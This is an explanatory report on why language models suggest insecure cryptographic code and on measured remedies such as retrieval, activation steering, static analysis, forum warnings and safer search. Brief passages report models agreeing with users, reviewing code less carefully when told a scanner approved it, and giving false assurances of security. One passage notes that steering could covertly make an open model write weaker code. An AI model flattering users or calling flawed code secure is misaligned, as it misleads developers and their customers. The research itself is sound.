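GPT-3.5 fixed many of its answers to forum questions when researchers asked for a "secure" solution, but in CIPHER, asking for secure code lowered the rate of flawed programs by only a few percentage points. Such a request doesn't specify what "secure" requires. Developers can also give the model reliable reference material, check its code, or choose a library that is harder to misuse. Model makers, forums and search engines can also help reduce insecure suggestions.

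### An instruction compared with reference material

Lu and colleagues compared eleven ways of asking GPT-5.5 and Llama 3.3 for Java security code. They took twelve kinds of task from Mousavi's test, nine about cryptography and three about TLS connections, and wrote three wordings of each. Each model answered every wording 30 times for each way of asking, which gave 23,760 programs. A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the library the task required. The researchers ran CryptoGuard on the valid programs, and one researcher also reviewed every program by hand.

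In one condition, the researchers added an instruction that included the sentence "You must always produce secure, modern code using the standard APIs." In most of the others, they used retrieval, in which a search added the five best matches for each task to the model's input. The search drew on a collection of 2,954 passages, nearly all from official Java documentation and guides. The collection also had 7 passages from OWASP, 20 complete programs that the researchers had checked for misuse, and 13 short descriptions of typical mistakes.

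The keyword search looked for passages that shared words with the task. The other searches, called "dense", used a separate model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects even if they used different words. The three models tested came from Jina, Qwen and OpenAI. The table shows the share of valid programs with at least one misuse.

| Added to the task | Llama 3.3 | GPT-5.5 |
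|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Keyword search | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Dense search (Jina) | 25.8% | 5.6% |
| Dense search (Qwen) | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| Dense search (OpenAI) | 29.5% | 7.4% |
| Passages chosen by hand | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Library documentation only | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Official guides only | 39.4% | 14.0% |
| Code examples only | 21.4% | 10.5% |
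| Descriptions of mistakes only | 29.5% | 0.0% |

The instruction lowered GPT-5.5's rate of insecure suggestions by 18.9 percentage points, somewhat less than the 22.4 to 31.0 points from dense search. It lowered Llama's rate by only 5.2 points, compared with 29.0 to 32.7 for dense search. The likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 could already write the better code but didn't do so without prompting, while Llama had to be shown the code first. No experiment combined the instruction with retrieval, so it's unclear how much the two together would lower the rate.

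Keyword search helped GPT-5.5 about as much as the weakest dense search, but it helped Llama little. For half of the 36 task descriptions, keyword search found none of the passages the researchers had chosen by hand. The dense searches found at least one for 86% to 92% of the descriptions.

With only the 20 code examples to draw on, Llama produced valid programs without detected misuse in 76.7% of all attempts, compared with 37.4% when it had only the task. GPT-5.5 improved from 59.8% to 89.5%. A small company could collect and check 20 programs in a few days. Library documentation helped least, perhaps because it describes every option a function accepts, including insecure ones.

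The ranking of the materials is uncertain, though, because there were only twelve kinds of task. Limiting the Qwen search to code examples lowered Llama's misuse rate by 6.4 points, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 22.0 points to a rise of 7.5.

### A list of known mistakes

GPT-5.5 did best with five of the 13 descriptions of mistakes in its input. Each description named a mistake, explained the danger and gave a rule for avoiding it. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,016 valid programs this way, and the researchers found no misuse in any of them.

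That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions came from the same list of misuses that the researchers used for scoring, so GPT-5.5 was in effect told what it would be graded on. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the result can't show how well the method would work on other flaws. The overlap also affects some of the other conditions, because about one in seven of the passages that the Jina search returned were descriptions of mistakes, as were some of the passages chosen by hand.

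But the overlap can't explain all of retrieval's benefit. The searches limited to official guides or code examples returned none of these descriptions and still lowered misuse by 19 to 37 points for Llama and 23 to 26 for GPT-5.5.

The scoring list also has no entry for missing authentication, and one of the twelve tasks is to encrypt in CBC mode. The 1,016 programs could therefore include many that use CBC without a MAC.

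The overlap is more of a problem for the experiment than for the remedy. A company that knows its own security rules has good reason to give them to the model. Adding "CBC without a MAC" to the list would probably help GPT-5.5 avoid that mistake too, though the researchers didn't test this.

With the list of mistakes, 94.1% of GPT-5.5's programs were valid, compared with 94.4% with the task alone, a difference of three programs out of 1,080. The paper describes the lower validity as a drawback of the list because 100% of programs were valid when the same search covered the full collection. If invalid programs count as failures, the list was the best of the eleven conditions for GPT-5.5.

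Llama's share of valid programs fell from 90.1% to 85.1%, and 29.5% of the valid ones still had a misuse. Llama did better with complete programs, possibly because a warning against a constant salt doesn't include the instructions a weaker model needs to generate and store a random one.

GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, and the models wrote each program in a single attempt, without seeing compiler errors or running tests. A coding agent that reasons and revises might make fewer mistakes even without retrieval, which would leave retrieval less to correct. The study also evaluated only the code, so it doesn't show whether the added material made the models more likely to warn a user about a flaw or less likely to call flawed code secure.

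### Steering the model from inside

CrypSteer, by the same group at the University of Auckland, changes the numbers inside a model while it writes, whereas retrieval changes the text the model reads. Each layer of the model produces a long list of these numbers for every token. Lu and colleagues looked for a pattern in them that distinguishes secure from insecure cryptographic code.

1. They gave the model the secure and insecure versions of a program and averaged the numbers at one layer over each program. Subtracting one average from the other gave the effect of the repair: d = h(secure) − h(insecure).
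2. They averaged these differences over four variants of each program, which left 12,000, and scaled each one to length 1. Without scaling, a few kinds of repair would have dominated, since some changed the numbers 14 to 22 times as much as others.
3. They searched for one direction, v, that many of the scaled differences share. The method finds the directions that account for most of the differences and picks the one that agrees with the most kinds of repair.
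4. While the model wrote a new program, they added a fixed amount of v to its numbers at every step: h′ = h + σv. Here σ measures how widely the model's numbers normally vary between programs.

Replacing ECB and randomising a salt are different repairs, but they have a direction in common. Suppose the model had only two numbers per token, and the scaled differences for these two repairs were (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both repairs raise the first number, while one raises the second and the other lowers it. The shared direction is then (1, 0), and adding it moves the model towards both repairs.

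The real pattern is similar but weaker. Different kinds of repair pointed in nearly unrelated directions (their average cosine similarity was about 0.1, where 1 means identical). But when the shared direction was computed from 70% of the original programs, 89% to 98% of the repairs to the remaining programs pointed at least partly in that direction.

They tested the method on five small open models, collecting 6,000 programs from each model with and without steering.

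| Model | Secure, before | Secure, after | Secure and valid, before | Secure and valid, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 77.1% | 47.5% | 57.2% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 21.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% | 67.0% | 44.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | 61.9% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 60.9% |

Steering raised the share of secure programs by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points, but it raised the share that were both secure and valid by only 2.32 to 9.67 points. In four of the five models, it also made programs less likely to pass the basic checks, and doubling its strength made this worse.

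Subtracting the direction instead lowered Llama's share of secure programs from 62% to 33%. This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice of code and isn't just correlated with it. It also means that someone who distributes an open model could make it write less secure code without changing its prompts.

The shared direction also improved security by 3.9 to 13.2 points when the researchers left one kind of misuse out of step 3 and tested the model on that kind. CrypSteer might therefore help with missing authentication as well, but testing this would require new pairs of programs, because its data treats CBC, which doesn't authenticate data, as the secure alternative to ECB.

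Averaging the scaled differences, without the more elaborate search in step 3, produces much of the gain. Averaging alone raised Llama's share of secure programs to 74.9%, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better with it than with CrypSteer.

A developer who uses ChatGPT can't apply this method, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers. A company that runs an open model or the maker of a commercial one could. The gains from steering look smaller than those from dense search, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Steering also acts only on the code, and the steering study didn't measure whether a steered model says anything different about a program's security.

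### Checking the code afterwards

A static analyser checks a program without running it. CryptoGuard, for example, can trace the value used to create a key in a Java program back to its source to see whether it came from a constant. Unlike a model, an analyser gives the same result every time, regardless of what the user says about the code.

CryptoGuard's results depend heavily on the test. It found between 71% and 100% of the misuses in each category of CryptoAPI-Bench, but only 49% of known misuses in Mousavi's trial on code from GPT-4. General analysers can do worse on cryptography, as CodeQL did on the Rust programs.

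Firouzi and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 could find the misuses instead. They asked it to assess each of the benchmark's 171 programs three times, first with a plain request and then with long, tailored prompts. In the tailored prompts, they told it to act as a cryptography expert, broke each security rule into steps and included worked examples. They scored its answers with the F-measure, which combines the share of misuses found with the share of alarms that were correct.

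| Category | CryptoGuard | GPT-3.5, plain request | GPT-3.5, tailored prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ECB mode | 92% | 92% | 97% |
| Predictable key | 77% | 92% | 95% |
| Constant IV | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Constant salt | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Too few iterations | 77% | 59% | 85% |
| Average of all 12 categories | 87% | 86% | 95% |

High scores are easy to get on this test because 136 of the 171 programs contain a misuse. A reviewer who called every program insecure would find all 136, raise 35 false alarms and score 2 × 136 / (2 × 136 + 35), or about 89%. This is slightly higher than the averages for CryptoGuard and for GPT-3.5 with the plain request.

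Twenty of the 35 correct programs contain insecure code that never runs. In one, a method uses the outdated cipher RC2 unless the number it receives is greater than 1, and the program always passes it 2. GPT-3.5 raised a false alarm in 54 of 60 assessments of such programs with the plain request, and in 19 with the tailored prompts. CryptoGuard also flagged the RC2 program. A cautious reviewer might want that alarm, since another programmer could later call the method with 1.

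In one program, GPT-3.5 also correctly read the number of iterations as 1,020 but then reported that this was less than 1,000, a mistake no analyser would make. A sensible combination would have the model find the value and an ordinary program compare it with the limit. Analysers, however, can miss ECB when a programmer writes "aes/ecb" in lower case, which GPT-3.5 recognised.

The tailored prompts included an explicit warning about CBC, because without it GPT-3.5 recommended CBC whatever the context. The researchers had to know that CBC was a problem before they could get the model to report it. A developer who doesn't know this would leave out the warning and might get an answer saying that her program is secure. Review by a model is mainly a way to supply missing warnings, but a reviewer that misses the same problem as the code's author can add an unfounded assurance.

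Later models, such as GPT-4.1, are better reviewers, though most of the evidence isn't about cryptography. As CIPHER's judge, GPT-4o found most of the real flaws in cryptographic code, but it worked from a list of possible flaws, just as the tailored prompts told GPT-3.5 what to look for.

Some models also review code less reliably when the user says that a scanner has approved it. A review is therefore more reliable in a new conversation that contains the code and the security rules but no remarks about who wrote or approved the code.

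### Warnings and safer examples on the forum

Developers could avoid many flaws if Stack Overflow pointed them to more secure code. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) looked for a secure alternative to each of 6,442 insecure Java snippets from the site. They found one that served the same purpose for 99.4% of the snippets.

Researchers built a version of Stack Overflow that used a neural network to mark insecure code and explain the problem. The site listed posts with similar but secure code below each warning, and showed a reminder if a reader copied the insecure code anyway. Its search ranked posts with only secure code higher.

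The researchers then gave 27 people, mostly students, an hour to solve five programming tasks with the site's help. Sixteen used the modified version, and eleven used a version without the warnings.

| Task | Secure solutions with the modified site |
|---|---:|
| Choose a cipher and mode | 86.7% |
| Create a key | 84.6% |
| Accept only one server's certificate | 76.9% |
| Create an IV | 46.2% |
| Set up a TLS connection | 38.5% |

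Without the warnings, 40% of the solutions for creating a key and 33% of those for the certificate task were secure. Most participants chose a good cipher with or without the warnings (81.8% without). The improvements for IVs and TLS were not statistically significant. Participants who used the modified site wrote working code about as often as the others.

The experiment is small enough that a single participant can shift the results. Fischer and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the key task, but their percentages appear to mean 11 of 13 solutions against 4 of 10, and a standard chi-square test on those counts gives p of about 0.03. The modified site very likely helped overall, but it's hard to say by how much.

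Warnings did not prevent every insecure solution. For the IV task, four insecure solutions used code that the neural network had wrongly recommended as secure. In the others, participants combined a line that creates an IV, taken from one recommended post, with an empty array from another. Each piece was fine in its original post, but together they produced an all-zero IV. For the TLS task, every insecure solution used code that carried a clear warning.

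Most of the effect seems to have come from the reminder, and participants clicked on the recommended posts only 22 times. Both groups copied insecure code at about the same rate, but those who saw the reminder tended to discard the code and look for something else. Timing may matter for coding assistants too. A warning at the end of a long answer is easy to miss, while one that appears when the developer saves or runs the code comes as they are deciding whether to use it. Nobody appears to have compared these two timings.

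On the forum, the measure addresses missing warnings directly and insecure code indirectly. It also counters a false impression of safety, because readers see the warning next to the answer's score and accepted mark. But none of the five tasks required a MAC, so the experiment did not test whether participants would have added one.

### Safer search results

Developers often reach forum pages through a search engine. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021), 192 developers used Google for programming tasks. They had a 23% chance of getting at least one insecure result among the top three, more than twice their chance of getting a secure one.

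The researchers then built a search engine that moved secure and relevant pages into the top three places and insecure ones further down. They compared it with the original Google in a second experiment with 218 participants. In the modified engine, 83% of results were secure, while 68% of the original's results were insecure. Participants' clicks showed a similar difference, with 67% going to secure pages in the modified engine and 84% going to insecure pages in the original.

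Participants who used the modified engine more wrote more secure code and more working code. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the two groups would be, because participants decided how often to search, and skilled programmers may search more or better.

Re-ranking doesn't require developers to notice or understand it, whereas a warning requires them to stop and think, and people get used to warnings. But with re-ranking, developers get better code without learning what was wrong with the alternative, so they may be no better at judging the next program.

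Few people now ask questions on Stack Overflow, so changes to its pages would reach fewer developers directly than in 2019. But language models still search the site, and a search tool for models could use the same ranking. Lu and colleagues' results suggest this would help, since both models they tested wrote safer code when retrieval supplied programs that someone had checked. The ranking would need up-to-date rules, or it could put an answer that uses CBC without a MAC first and present it to the model as the secure choice.

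### Training data and library defaults

Model developers could also remove or correct insecure code before training. Tony and colleagues recommended this for cryptographic code from GitHub in 2022, but nobody appears to have published how much it affects encryption. The experiment with corrected copies of forum and GitHub code would measure this.

An automatic filter makes the same mistakes as the analyser it uses, so one built on CryptoGuard might leave about half of the misuses in place. Deleting whole pages would also remove useful material, since InCoder solved more programming problems when its training data included Stack Overflow. Correcting the code and keeping the page avoids that loss but takes far more work.

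If filtering insecure code out of the training data worked, models would write less of it, but the effect on warnings is harder to predict. A model trained on no examples of ECB, and no objections to it, might be less likely to write ECB but also less likely to recognise it in a user's program. Keeping the insecure examples together with clear corrections might therefore teach the model more.

Libraries could remove the choice. Google's Tink, for example, has an interface that takes a message, creates the nonce, and returns an authenticated ciphertext. With this interface, the developer with the Java application couldn't forget the MAC or reuse her IV, because she would never handle either. She could still write the key into the program, where no encryption library can protect it.

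The evidence from human programmers is mixed. Acar and colleagues compared several cryptographic libraries, including some designed to be simple. According to Fischer and colleagues' summary, the simplified libraries led to safer code but significantly fewer working solutions, and developers went back to Stack Overflow for examples. A library can also keep its old interface and show advice when a program uses a risky option. In one experiment with this approach, 73% of the participants who received the advice fixed their insecure code.

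A library's design also affects the code that language models write, as de Moura and colleagues' test showed with the Python library for checking tokens. No comparable measurement appears to exist for authenticated encryption. The results there could be less favourable, because models have been trained on far more examples of Java's standard library than of newer libraries, and they may invent functions for a library with few examples. Supplying the library's documentation through retrieval could reduce these errors.

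Existing benchmarks can also miss the benefit. Lu and colleagues counted a program as invalid if it didn't use the library the task called for, so a model that answered an encryption task with Tink would have failed even if its program was the safest.

Changing the default in Java's or .NET's standard library would reach the most programs, including those that models write in the old style. But it would stop existing programs from reading their own data, because a program that specifies only "AES" relies on the ECB default to decrypt. A library could avoid this by refusing to encrypt new data in ECB or CBC while still decrypting old data, though programs that use those modes would need changes before they could encrypt anything new.

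### What official guidance asks of developers

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) covers software that people create by describing it to an AI tool in ordinary language. The tool writes the code, but this government advice leaves the user responsible for directing the work and validating the results.

Under the guidance, organisations should match the amount of review and testing to the risk. An internal prototype without sensitive data needs less than a tool that handles passwords or personal information. The developer's application sends customers' details over a network, so it needs more, and someone who understands encryption should review it before release. According to the guidance, secure code still takes technical expertise, and many people turn to these tools because they lack it.

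The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that models tend to agree with their users, and tells readers not to treat a model's agreement as proof that code is secure. It recommends neutral questions. Instead of "AES-CBC is secure, right?", a developer could ask, "Which attacks does this code prevent, and which does it leave open?" This advice is consistent with Shahriar and colleagues' results, but the guidance doesn't include a measurement of how much neutral questions help. Firouzi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a neutral request, and it still approved CBC.

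The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a guide to standing instructions for coding assistants in August 2025. The group suggests telling the assistant to use established libraries instead of inventing its own methods (OpenSSF, 2025). For example, it suggests a ready-made bcrypt function for passwords in Java and .NET's own cryptography in C#.

That is good advice against home-made ciphers, but it doesn't specify a mode. .NET's own AES class uses CBC by default, so an assistant could follow the instruction exactly and still leave out authentication. A better instruction for the developer's project would name AES-GCM with a new nonce for every message, forbid keys in the source code, and require a test that changes one bit of the ciphertext and checks that decryption fails. The Rust study gives some support for naming the method.

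Some officials want toolmakers to do more of the work. At the 2026 RSA Conference, a security industry event, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called for safeguards that would let well-trained AI tools write software that is secure by design, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks*. For encryption, toolmakers could start by building in the measures that developers now have to set up themselves: checked examples, an analyser that runs on every program, and a bit-flipping test for any code that decrypts network data.
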